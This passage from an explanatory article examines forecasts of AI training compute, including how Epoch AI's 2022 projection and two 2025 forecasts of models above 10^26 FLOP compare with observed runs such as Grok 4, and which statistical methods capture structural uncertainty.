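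Even 20 independent projections would be too few to measure coverage well. The probability that all 20 outcomes fall inside their bands is 36 percent if the bands have 95 percent coverage and 12 percent if they have 90 percent coverage, so a perfect record would be only weak evidence for the higher figure. Bands with 95 percent coverage would miss one outcome in 20 on average.

The projection's smooth paths made no allowance for a single unusually large model such as Grok 4, which landed above the projected range. If the forecaster had added random variation around each path with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, or a factor of two, the upper edge in July 2025 would have been about 10^26.85 FLOP instead of 10^26.49, and the range would have included Grok 4.

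Events so far have also tested the growth rate much more than the trend-change date, which causes most of the uncertainty in later decades. Continued fast growth up to mid-2025 is evidence against the simulated paths that slowed almost immediately. The lower edge of the 2030 band is 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 is already at 5.0 × 10^26. Unless Epoch AI revises Grok 4's figure downwards, almost any new record by 2030 would be above that lower edge.

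### The next test

Since September 2025, forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) have been estimating the chance that a developer will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP, twice the compute of Grok 4, and publish it before 1 June 2027. They give separate probabilities for American and non-American developers.

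The 2022 projection implies that compute is more likely than not to be above 10^27 FLOP on 1 June 2027. Its median reaches 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2026, and the 95 percent interval for that crossing runs from about April 2026 to early 2031. By 1 June 2027 the median is 10^27.24 FLOP. The published figures don't give the exact share of simulated paths above 10^27 FLOP on that date, but it is probably between two-thirds and four-fifths.

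The timing could be close. At fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have appeared by the end of 2025. In the Transformer article, You didn't expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027, and only models published in the first five months of that year would count.

One candidate is xAI's Grok 5. A SpaceX stock-market filing that Willison (2026) quoted in May describes the model as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", a data centre with computing power equal to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The whole site could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in only weeks, by You's estimate of the chips needed. But the company is renting part of its computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. By June, it had missed several release dates, according to the Swedish news site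 Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*.

The answer may also depend on what developers disclose. The RAND Forecasting Initiative will use a developer's own statement if there is one, and otherwise Epoch AI's estimate, even if Epoch AI rates it as speculative. A secret training run whose compute nobody can estimate wouldn't count, although the 2022 projection covers such runs.

With either answer, the known record will probably stay within the projection's band, which runs from 10^26.00 to 10^27.75 FLOP on 1 June 2027. If the answer is no, the record will be between Grok 4's 10^26.70 and 10^27 FLOP, below the median but well above the lower edge. If the answer is yes, the record will exceed the upper edge only if the new model used more than about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, 11 times as much as Grok 4.

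## How do forecasts of the number of large AI models use the method?

Forecasting how many models will exceed a compute threshold takes one more step than forecasting the largest training run, because the forecaster must also simulate how developers divide compute among models. Two forecasts from spring 2025 do this. Kumar and Manning start with all the compute used for AI and divide it into models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts with the largest training run and then adds the smaller ones.

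### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning ran their simulation 1,000 times. Each run goes through the same steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI, using a growth rate with some random noise.
2. Set aside a share of it for training.
3. Give part of the training compute to the year's largest model.
4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes.
5. Count the models above each threshold.

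An example with invented numbers shows how dividing training compute among models of different sizes gives a count. Suppose AI uses 10^28 FLOP in a year, half of it for training, and the largest model uses a fifth of the training compute, or 10^27 FLOP. Suppose also that 90 percent of the training compute goes to models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, which average 4 × 10^26. That is enough compute for about 11 models. If the next 9 percent goes to models a tenth as large, there is enough for about 11 of those too, because the compute and the average model size are both a tenth of what they were.

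Now let total compute grow tenfold, with the same division. The largest model uses 10^28 FLOP, and there are still about 11 models within a factor of ten of it. But the number of new models above 10^26 FLOP has doubled from 11 to 22, because two tenfold size ranges are now above that threshold instead of one. As a rule of thumb,

new models above a threshold each year ≈ models per tenfold range × log₁₀(largest model ÷ threshold)

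In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises every year, while the median number within a factor of ten of the largest model so far stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

The forecast for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90 percent intervals for the total number of models released by then, not just those released in 2028.

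### Averaging two growth rates

Kumar and Manning averaged two estimates of annual compute growth, 6.3-fold and 3.4-fold, into a single rate of 4.1-fold, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. An equal average would be 4.85-fold, so theirs is equivalent to giving the slower estimate roughly three-quarters of the weight.

The noise is too small to reflect the disagreement between the two sources. About 90 percent of draws fall between 3.3 and 4.9, and 6.3 is 4.4 standard deviations above the average. A draw that high would occur about once in 185,000 draws, so a simulation with 1,000 runs in effect excludes one of the sources. If the noise changes every year within a run, fast and slow years partly cancel, which further narrows the spread in long-run growth.

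Averaging two estimates makes sense when they measure the same thing imperfectly, because their errors tend to offset each other. Even then, the gap between them is evidence of how large the errors are. Two independent measurements that differ by 2.9 imply a standard error of about 1.45 for their equally weighted average, nearly three times the noise in the simulation.

If the estimates describe different futures, a mixture is more suitable. In each run, the computer picks either 3.4, with a probability of about 75 percent, or 6.3, with about 25 percent, then adds the noise. The average rate is still about 4.1, but the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 1.3. The drawback is that few runs have a growth rate near 5, although nothing suggests that 5 is less plausible than 6.3. A forecaster who finds the whole range believable could instead draw from one broad distribution with 3.4 and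 6.3 well inside it.

How much this matters depends on the quantity being forecast. The table applies the rule of thumb above to different growth rates. It assumes that 15 new models appear each year in every tenfold range of training compute, and that the largest model in 2023 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4. If the largest model's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rule gives 8 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, 25 by the end of 2026 and 87 by the end of 2028, all within Kumar and Manning's intervals.

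| Growth a year | Growth in compute, 2023 to 2028 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 120-fold | 45 |
| 3.4-fold | 450-fold | 70 |
| 4.1-fold | 1,160-fold | 87 |
| 6.3-fold | 9,900-fold | 127 |

The two source estimates differ by a factor of 22 in compute after five years, but by less than a factor of two in the number of models. The count depends on the logarithm of the largest model's compute, so it is not very sensitive to the growth rate. In this simplified version, noise in the growth rate produces a range of only about 66 to 103 models, so most of the width of Kumar and Manning's interval must come from other inputs.

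Replacing the average with the mixture, with the other uncertainties unchanged, would modestly widen the simplified version's 90 percent interval, from about 48–158 models to about 40–175. But using the average would be a serious mistake in a forecast of the largest training run.

The table includes 2.6-fold growth because the world's AI computing capacity grew by that much in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page for November 2026. This rate is below both estimates that Kumar and Manning used, and three standard deviations below their average. However, the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year because leading developers have been taking a larger share of the supply. A simulation that starts with total compute can account for this only by letting the largest model's share rise.

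### Three scenarios with a simulation inside each

Epoch AI calculates the largest training run from the hardware a developer can buy:

training compute = (investment ÷ cost per chip) × useful speed per chip × training time

At the start of 2025 the largest training cluster cost about $3 billion. Epoch AI puts the cost of an Nvidia H100 chip at $24,000 to $48,000, including servers and networking, so at the middle of that range the cluster would have about 83,000 chips. If each chip has a top speed of about 1.4 × 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent utilisation, 100 days of training would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to estimates of the compute used to train Grok 3.

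To simulate the smaller models, Epoch AI starts with the distribution of training compute among notable models from 2010 to 2024, measured relative to the largest run. It reshapes this distribution so that the right number of models have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. For each forecast year, it then draws as many models as it expects developers to release and counts those above each threshold.

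Three of the inputs differ between scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

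Epoch AI fixes a trend-change date for each scenario instead of drawing one at random. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and investment then stops growing. In the other two, rapid growth lasts until 2030. Investment then grows 20 percent a year in the median scenario and 30 percent in the aggressive one.

The scenarios combine trends with judgement. The median scenario extends the historical 18 percent annual growth in the number of notable models with known compute, while the conservative one has only three or four more models each year than the year before. For investment and the number of models near the frontier, Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for forecasts and chose trajectories that roughly matched their average. It set part of the aggressive scenario to match an earlier staff forecast from July 2024, whose average 90th percentile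 was 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

Epoch AI then checked whether the world could supply enough electricity. Its first median and aggressive scenarios required too much, so it made the largest 2030 cluster cheaper in both. The median scenario's cluster now costs $200 billion instead of about $300 billion, and the aggressive scenario's costs $1 trillion, half the original figure. Training in the median scenario would then use about 50 gigawatts in 2030, half of what Epoch AI expected all AI to use. The aggressive scenario would still need about 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considered plausible but unlikely.

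The median scenario's inputs imply that training compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year, although Epoch AI intends them to continue the trend of 4.6-fold annual growth. Investment rises from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, or about 2.3-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year and training time 1.13-fold. By 2030 the largest run would be between a fifth and a quarter of the size the trend implies. The effect on the number of models above 10^26 FLOP should be much smaller, for the same reason that the growth rate matters little in Kumar and Manning's forecast.

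### What the 80 percent bands cover

Within each scenario, Epoch AI simulates the three remaining inputs: chip performance per dollar, training time and the way compute is spread among models. The results give the shaded 80 percent bands on its charts, which show the uncertainty that would remain if the scenario were right. The bands leave out uncertainty about investment, the total number of models and the number near the frontier, because each scenario fixes those. They therefore don't include the 33-fold difference between the conservative and aggressive scenarios in the cost of the largest cluster in 2030.

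Epoch AI varied the six inputs one at a time, each from its lowest to its highest value, and measured the effect on the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. Chip performance and training time had little effect. The spread of compute among models mattered a lot throughout, and using the pattern from 2010 instead of 2017 could change the count by up to a factor of two. The total number of models, which the bands leave out, became more important over time. The number of models near the frontier was very important at first but mattered little by 2030, when 10^26 FLOP would be an average size for a notable model.

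Calculating an overall 80 percent interval would require a probability for each scenario, which Epoch AI doesn't give. Suppose the conservative and aggressive scenarios each had a probability of 25 percent and their results barely overlapped with the median scenario's. The interval for 2030 would then run from slightly below 61 models to slightly above 528. If each had a probability of only 5 percent, the interval would lie within the median scenario's results.

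The outer scenarios may well deserve low probabilities because each sets three inputs to an extreme at once. If investment, the number of models and the number near the frontier each had a 10 percent chance of being as low as in the conservative scenario, and were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. They are unlikely to be independent, since disappointing AI progress would discourage both large clusters and new competitors. Epoch AI acknowledges that low investment need not be highly concentrated, but it combined the two assumptions because they give the lowest count.

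Epoch AI's range from 61 to 528 shows what different assumptions lead to, but it has no stated probability. Kumar and Manning's intervals come from a single simulation and have a stated probability, which is only as reliable as the input distributions. For the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning expect 12 to 38 models above 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch AI's scenarios range from about 10 to 80.

### Testing the forecasts on past data

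Kumar and Manning compared their model with the number of AI models above various thresholds from 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside its 90 percent interval. But they had fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included those counts, so the result shows only that it can describe those years. Fitting it to data that ended in 2019 would have tested its forecasting much better.

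Every count fell inside its 90 percent interval, but with many independent counts, about one in ten should fall outside. This is only weak evidence that the intervals are too wide, because the counts are closely related. A model above 10^25 FLOP is also above every lower threshold.

To test its forecasting method, Epoch AI used only models released up to the end of 2022 to predict how many new models in 2024 would exceed each of four high thresholds. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. The longer forecast is more impressive because its data ended before GPT-3 and the rise of large language models.

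Some of the error is unavoidable. If releases are partly a matter of chance, a forecaster who correctly expects 20 models will still be off by about 3.6 on average. An error of 5 is therefore good when 20 models pass a threshold in a year, but poor when only 5 do. The count for 2024 was also probably incomplete when Epoch AI ran the test in 2025.

Epoch AI's tests didn't cover the whole method. They extended the past trend in training compute instead of calculating compute from investment, chip performance and training time, so the results are little evidence for or against the investment scenarios. Epoch AI also reported the average error but not how often the outcome fell inside the bands. So no test on unseen data shows whether either forecast's intervals have the right width.

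### The counts so far

The latest public counts are below most of the forecasts for 10^26 FLOP.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, 90 percent interval | 3 to 11 | 12 to 38 |
| Epoch AI, median scenario | about 10 | about 30 |
| Publicly identified | 3 | at least 3 |

Two of the three identified models, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, whose newest entries date from mid-2025. The third is Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is speculative, and its notes give a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Without Claude Opus 4, the count at the end of 2025 would be two, just below Kumar and Manning's interval.

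The true number is probably higher, because some of the eight listed models without a compute figure could be above 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI rates that estimate as low-precision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. That conclusion barely narrows the number, since it is consistent with almost any count above zero.

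Missing data affect all these counts. For 2023, Epoch AI knew of 70 notable base models but had compute estimates for only 44. New models also enter the database with a delay. In an older copy of the database, the yearly number of notable models starts falling earlier than in the newer copy, so at least part of the apparent decline comes from this delay. The delay should matter less than secrecy for the largest models, which usually qualify for inclusion as soon as they come out.

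The count can also depend on what is considered a separate model. Epoch AI's forecast counts training runs and treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. The EU's guidelines treat a modified model as new if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A regulator using that rule could count more models than Epoch AI does from the same releases, especially if developers keep using more compute for post-training.

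The growth rate doesn't seem to explain the shortfall at the end of 2025. With 4.1-fold growth from GPT-4, the simplified calculation puts the largest model of 2025 at 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, almost equal to the current estimate for Grok 3 and somewhat below Grok 4. Yet it gives eight models above 10^26 FLOP, while outsiders can identify only three. Either developers have kept the compute of several such models secret, or fewer developers than usual trained models close in size to the largest.

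There is good evidence that some developers didn't follow. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer, GPT-4.5's release had also disappointed many people and strengthened doubts inside AI companies about scaling up pretraining. Kumar and Manning's method can represent such a change by lowering the share of compute used for training, and Epoch AI's can do so by lowering the number of models near the frontier. Neither method could have estimated the change from data that ended before it.

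The count for the end of 2026 is much harder to judge because no public list covers the models released since mid-2025. At least one may be far above the threshold. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an online analysis, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. To reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval, the count would need nine more models above the threshold, whether released since Grok 4 or released earlier and missed by outsiders. That is possible with several large developers in the United States and China, but reaching the top of the interval would take 35 more, which looks much less likely.

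The forecast does better at the lower threshold. Besides the 33 models on its list, Epoch AI had found another 22 by mid-2025 that it thought were probably below 10^25 FLOP but couldn't rule out. Reaching Kumar and Manning's median of 165 by the end of 2028 would take another 31 to 38 models a year. That pace seems achievable, because *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. Developers can now exceed 10^25 FLOP with a small part of their compute, so the count at this level depends less on whether a few companies decide to attempt a record-size training run.

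## What uncertainty does the band leave out, and which methods include more of it?

A simulated band includes uncertainty about the numbers in a formula (parameter uncertainty). It leaves out uncertainty about whether the formula is right (structural uncertainty), because every path uses the same formula. In Epoch AI's 2022 projection, for example, growth slows exactly once on all 10,000 paths.

### What a single slowdown rules out

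Six plausible developments have zero probability in the projection.

| Development | How including it would change the band |
|---|---|
| Growth speeds up beyond the fast rate | The upper edge rises |
| Growth stops, or compute falls | The lower edge drops |
| Growth changes again after the slowdown | Both edges move outwards, mostly in later decades |
| Record runs come in jumps, with pauses between them | Both edges move outwards, most noticeably in the first few years |
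| The estimate of compute in 2022 is wrong | Both edges move outwards, most noticeably in the first few years |
| AI progress changes investment | The upper edge rises if success attracts money, and the lower edge drops if disappointment drives it away |

Some of these would soon take compute outside the band. Five years of growing sixfold a year instead of fourfold would add 0.88 OOM, slightly more than the gap between the median and the band's upper edge in 2030. If the largest run followed the median until 2030 and then stopped growing, it would fall below the band in 2037.

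Uncertainty about the starting level matters much less in the long run. Epoch AI's formula starts every path from the same compute in 2022, but even Epoch's most confident compute estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.29 OOM. Adding an independent error of that size would widen the 2025 band from 0.8 to about 1.4 OOM, but would widen the 2080 band, already 9.1 OOM wide, by less than 1 percent.

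Feedback from AI progress to investment is harder to add, because it requires a model of the economy. Epoch AI took a step in that direction in 2023 with an interactive model for forecasting when transformative AI might arrive. On each path, spending on the largest training run grows at a randomly drawn rate but levels off as it approaches a randomly drawn share of world output. If S is what spending would be without a limit and L is the limit, actual spending is

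L × (1 − e^(−S/L))

Paths with faster growth therefore reach the limit sooner, which the 2022 projection's independent draws didn't allow for. But world output still grows at a rate that doesn't depend on AI. With full feedback, AI would raise output, which would pay for more AI.

A more realistic model can produce a narrower band. Epoch AI notes that simple extrapolations can produce wider distributions than models that explain investment, and can overstate the chance that transformative AI is a very long way off. Adding a mechanism to a model can remove possible futures as well as add them. For example, a spending limit removes paths on which a single training run costs more than the world's economic output.

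Forecasters can turn any of these structural assumptions into a parameter by adding it to the formula and giving it its own distribution, but nobody can list every way a formula might be wrong.

### Projection or prediction?

Epoch AI described its 2022 results as "projections, not predictions". The results were meant to show what would happen if 70 years of trends continued, rather than Epoch's best guess about the future. Epoch thought Moore's law might well break down within a few decades. It also expected compute to take substantially longer than 20 months to double once budgets grew only as fast as the economy.

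So the authors expected less compute in the later decades than their simulation produced. Almost none of the simulated paths include growth as slow as they expected, because the narrowed range of slow rates keeps the doubling time close to 20 months.

A forecast labeled as conditional is often useful even though its band leaves out uncertainty about the assumption behind it. It shows what follows from that assumption, and readers who disagree can substitute their own. It also gives readers a baseline for noticing that a trend has changed.

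The defence works less well for the 95 percent band. If a reader thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the formula is roughly right, the chance that the outcome falls inside the band could be as low as 66.5 percent (0.70 × 95), if compute always fell outside the band when the formula was wrong, or as high as 96.5 percent, if it always stayed inside. A reader with no idea how likely the formula is to be roughly right can't turn the stated 95 percent into a probability that the outcome will fall inside the band.

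Much of the band's width comes from the trend-change date, which Epoch AI set largely by judgement, so the projection isn't purely an extension of past trends.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to prove wrong. When the record rose above the band in 2025, a defender could have correctly replied that the projection did not allow for jumps, but that would not have helped someone who had planned for compute to stay inside the band.

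### Who chooses the inputs?

People using the same formula can choose very different inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent several months making and debating forecasts. Eighty were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 89 were experts on existential risk and related fields. Hadshar, working with the institute, compared some of their forecasts with the original inputs to Epoch AI's 2023 model.

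| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34 to 91 percent | 6.4 to 11 percent | 5.7 to 19.5 percent |
| Type of interval for growth | 80 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Median year for transformative AI in Epoch AI's model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

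Over five years, spending grows 4- to 26-fold under Epoch AI's interval and 1.4- to 1.7-fold under the superforecasters'. The dates in the last row also reflect different forecasts of algorithmic progress, but Hadshar found that spending growth made the most difference.

The intervals aren't directly comparable, partly because one is an 80 percent interval and the others are 90 percent. Epoch AI extended a recent trend, whereas Hadshar calculated the tournament's growth rates from forecasts of spending in 2024 and 2050, so those rates average over any plateau in between. The ends of the tournament intervals are also medians of the forecasters' individual 5th and 95th percentiles, so a few forecasters with extreme views hardly affect them.

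This matters because the forecasters discussed structural change. Some expected costs to level off or even fall after 2030. Others thought developers might train many small modules instead of one large model, or that AI might cause an economic explosion that made almost unlimited spending possible. One doubted that talking about a single AI experiment would still make sense in 2050. The forecasters who took an explosion seriously presumably gave very high 95th percentiles, but the group's interval hardly reflects them.

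The tournament's short-term forecasts have done badly. Hadshar reported in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023) that the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was already too low. The computation a dollar could buy was also outside their 90 percent interval, although they had forecast retail chip prices and large companies pay less. One team had expected a shortage of text to reduce near-term compute use. Less than five months after the tournament closed, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had used about eight times as much compute as PaLM, the previous record holder.

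The superforecasters' longer-term forecast also looks low. Hadshar calculated that their median forecast had spending doubling every 8.4 years, which would take it from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI later estimated that the hardware cost of a frontier model had already reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was probably too high, but it was off by a smaller factor.

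In October 2023, Epoch AI replaced its 80 percent interval for annual cost growth, 34 to 91 percent, with one of 146 to 246 percent, because it had decided to use the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the largest. The two intervals don't overlap. Epoch AI later estimated that the hardware cost of frontier models grows about 150 percent a year, which is near the bottom of the new interval and well above the old one.

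Spending reaches its limit much earlier with the new growth rates. The model's 80 percent interval for that limit is 0.0137 to 1.46 percent of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. If world output stayed constant, spending would grow from $60 million to the limit between about 2032 and 2058 at the old rates, and between about 2027 and 2034 at the new ones, depending on which ends of the growth and limit intervals one combines.

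The model's formula mattered even more than its inputs. Replacing Epoch AI's inputs with the superforecasters' reduced the model's probability of transformative AI by 2070 from 76 to 53 percent. When asked directly for this probability, the superforecasters gave a median of 3.75 percent. The survey defined transformative AI as world output growing more than 15 percent in a year, which may not match the model's definition exactly, but the gap is so large that many of them must have rejected the model's structure or its other inputs.

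### Simulating repeated trend changes

A forecast can allow for any number of trend changes instead of a single slowdown. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) presents a method for doing this with economic data. The method divides the past into regimes, each with its own trend and volatility, and treats them as draws from one common distribution. The more the past regimes differ from one another, the wider the range of possibilities for the next one.

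The simulation then moves forward one period at a time. The current regime continues with probability p, and otherwise a new one begins, with parameters drawn from the common distribution. The number of past breaks is uncertain, so the final forecast averages over several possible numbers, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. In an earlier version of the paper, Pesaran and colleagues (2004) applied the method to US Treasury bill rates, where it forecast better than methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons.

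For AI compute, this method would give some probability to acceleration, plateaus and second trend changes. But its estimates depend on past regimes, and AI has had about three: slow growth before 2010, very fast growth until about 2018, and somewhat slower growth since. Two breaks since 1952 imply roughly a 1 in 37 chance of a break each year, or a 24 percent chance of at least one in ten years, while counting from 2010 raises those estimates to 1 in 8 and 74 percent. The data can't show which starting date is right.

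The next regime's growth rate is even less certain. Earlier estimates put growth at roughly 0.18, 0.84 and 0.62 OOM a year in the three regimes. If these were three independent draws from a normal distribution, a 90 percent interval for a fourth would run from −0.59 to 1.68 OOM a year, or from compute falling by three-quarters every year to growing 48-fold. A forecaster would have to narrow this range with a prior, so the result would again depend mostly on judgement.

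Prophet, Facebook's forecasting program, uses a simpler version of the same idea. Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, describe a trend made of straight segments joined at changepoints. If the history has S changepoints in T periods, each future period has a probability of S/T of containing another changepoint. The program draws each change in the growth rate from a distribution centred on zero, scaled so that future changes have the same average size as past ones. Growth is as likely to speed up as to slow down, so the median forecast continues the latest trend.

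If this method were applied in yearly steps to the three AI regimes, using the frequency of breaks since 1952, its 95 percent band would reach about 4 OOM above and below the trend after ten years. If compute now grows fivefold a year, or 0.70 OOM, the trend adds 7 OOM in a decade and the upper edge would add 11, which would be unaffordable. Prophet can also use a trend that levels off at a ceiling, but the user must supply the ceiling, and choosing it again requires arguments about money and chips.

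Taylor and Letham designed Prophet for business data, typically daily figures forecast up to a year ahead. They call it a fairly strong assumption that future trend changes will be as frequent and as large as past ones, and they don't expect the intervals to have exactly the stated coverage. The record of AI training runs has two trend changes to learn from, whereas several years of daily data can contain many.

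### Learning from other technologies' errors

A forecaster with too little history can check the method on other technologies. Farmer and Lafond did this with the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. They repeatedly picked a past date, forecast later costs using only the data available by then, and recorded the errors. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on the five most recent yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead.

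Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average past change for each year ahead. Shocks are permanent, so an unusually cheap year lowers the forecast for every later year.

Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly changes, estimated from m of them. The expected squared error τ years ahead, measured in units of K², is

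(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The terms in the second bracket represent the accumulating shocks and the misjudged trend described earlier. The fraction at the front, which allows for error in K, is 2 when m is 5 but only 1.17 when m is 15.

This formula understated the squared errors by about half because the shocks weren't independent. A year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over to the next year, and chose the amount that matched the observed errors. This raises the typical error ten years ahead from 0.88 to 1.18 OOM, given 15 years of data and a K of 0.2 OOM.

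Farmer and Lafond didn't model trend breaks separately, but several of their 53 cost histories contain them, so the measured forecast errors include their effect. That is the method's main advantage over a simulation based on one formula. However, they dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because these showed no significant improvement, so the results describe technologies already known to have got cheaper. There was also some sign that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead.

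The AI data cover too few years and are too uneven to use this way on their own. From the end of 2022 to late 2026, the largest known training run grew by 1.3, 0, 1.0 and 0 OOM in successive years, which gives a K of 0.67. Even without the carry-over, the 95 percent band four years ahead would extend about 6 OOM in each direction, although the size of the largest run to date can't fall. The jumps and pauses also suggest that some shocks are temporary. If one developer does a very large run early, the next record may take longer to arrive, whereas in a random walk the whole jump would be permanent.

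Taking K from other technologies would be risky. Training compute is a quantity, like production, and Farmer and Lafond warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. Training compute also grows faster than any technology in their sample improved. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell 2.3-fold a year, and faster technologies tended to have larger shocks.

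The method works much better for the price of computation, which has a long history. With the carry-over included, 38 years of transistor data give a 95 percent range of about 1.6 OOM in each direction for the price of a transistor 20 years ahead. The range of slow growth rates in Epoch AI's 2022 projection produces only about 0.5 OOM in each direction over the same period. Transistor prices aren't the same as training compute, but the comparison suggests that Epoch AI treated Moore's law as more predictable than it has been.

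### Allowing for different kinds of persistence

The uncertainty of a long forecast depends on how long periods of unusually fast or slow growth last. If fast and slow years cancel out, average growth is easier to predict over 50 years than over ten. If the underlying growth rate drifts, average growth is harder to predict over the longer period. Decades of data are often consistent with both possibilities.

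Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, built intervals that allow for both cases and many in between. They start with a range of possible degrees of persistence, give them equal prior weight, and update the weights with the data. The resulting interval has the right coverage on average. They then widen it until it has at least the stated coverage for every pattern of persistence they consider, keeping its expected length as small as possible.

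The second step matters because, for the least favourable pattern, the initial 90 percent intervals covered the outcome only 81 percent of the time. Müller and Watson also tested the method on daily interest rates for US Treasury bills, using about a year of data at a time to forecast the average rate over the next six months. The 90 percent intervals calculated assuming no persistence covered 24 percent of the outcomes. The averaged intervals covered 73 percent and the widened ones 85 percent.

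The widening can be lopsided. For growth in US income per person over 25 years, the 90 percent interval is 0.9 to 3.0 percent a year without persistence and −0.3 to 3.0 percent with it. The lower edge falls because the slow growth at the end of the sample might continue. AI compute has recently grown unusually fast by historical standards, so the same reasoning would probably raise the upper edge of its interval most.

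Müller and Watson mostly used quarterly data covering about 65 years, and in their main tests they forecast half as far ahead as the data went back. By that standard, 16 years of deep-learning data would support an eight-year forecast. Their method also summarises the data by 12 averages that capture only movements lasting more than about a sixth of the sample. That threshold is about 11 years for 65 years of data but less than three years for 16 years of AI data, so the jumps between record runs would look like changes in long-run growth. The older data go back to 1952, but they include only 19 models from before 2010, too few for a regular yearly series.

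Müller and Watson acknowledge that their method, like any other, can fail if a large enough break occurs after the data end. In simulations where both the volatility and the persistence of growth kept changing, their widened 90 percent intervals contained the outcome as little as 79 percent of the time.

### Is a wider band better?

Any band can reach full coverage if it is wide enough. A forecast that the largest run in 2040 will use between 1 and 10^60 FLOP is almost certain to be right but useless. Forecasters therefore judge a band by its sharpness, or how narrow it is, as well as its coverage. Müller and Watson account for both by looking for the shortest interval that has the required coverage.

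A common score for a band adds its width to a penalty for each miss, and lower is better. For a 95 percent band, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest edge. Suppose one forecaster's bands are 1 OOM wide and sometimes miss by 0.2 OOM, while another's are 1.6 OOM wide and never miss. Each miss adds 40 × 0.2 = 8 points. With one miss in 20 forecasts, as a 95 percent band should have, the narrow bands average 1.4, which is better than the wide bands' 1.6. With two misses in 20, the narrow bands average 1.8, which is worse.

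By this standard, the superforecasters' range for spending growth was very sharp, but recent growth has been far outside it. A Prophet-style band reaching 4 OOM in each direction might well include the outcome, but it would be too wide to be much help in planning a power station. Adding jumps and starting error to the 2022 projection is easier to justify, because existing models provide some evidence of their size and they widen the band only modestly.

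Using several models doesn't guarantee a better band, because the models may make similar errors. *Wright's law* predicts costs from cumulative production, while a Moore's-law trend extends them over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Combining them would therefore add little protection against error. For AI compute, a trend fitted to past training runs and a model based on chip supply may fail for different reasons, so their disagreement is more informative.

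A band can also have a reasonable width by accident. The US Congressional Budget Office's 80 percent interval for income growth over 75 years roughly matched the one that Müller and Watson calculated, because two errors happened to cancel. The Office had ignored uncertainty in its estimates, which made its interval too narrow, and a possible tendency for slow periods to be followed by fast ones, which made it too wide.

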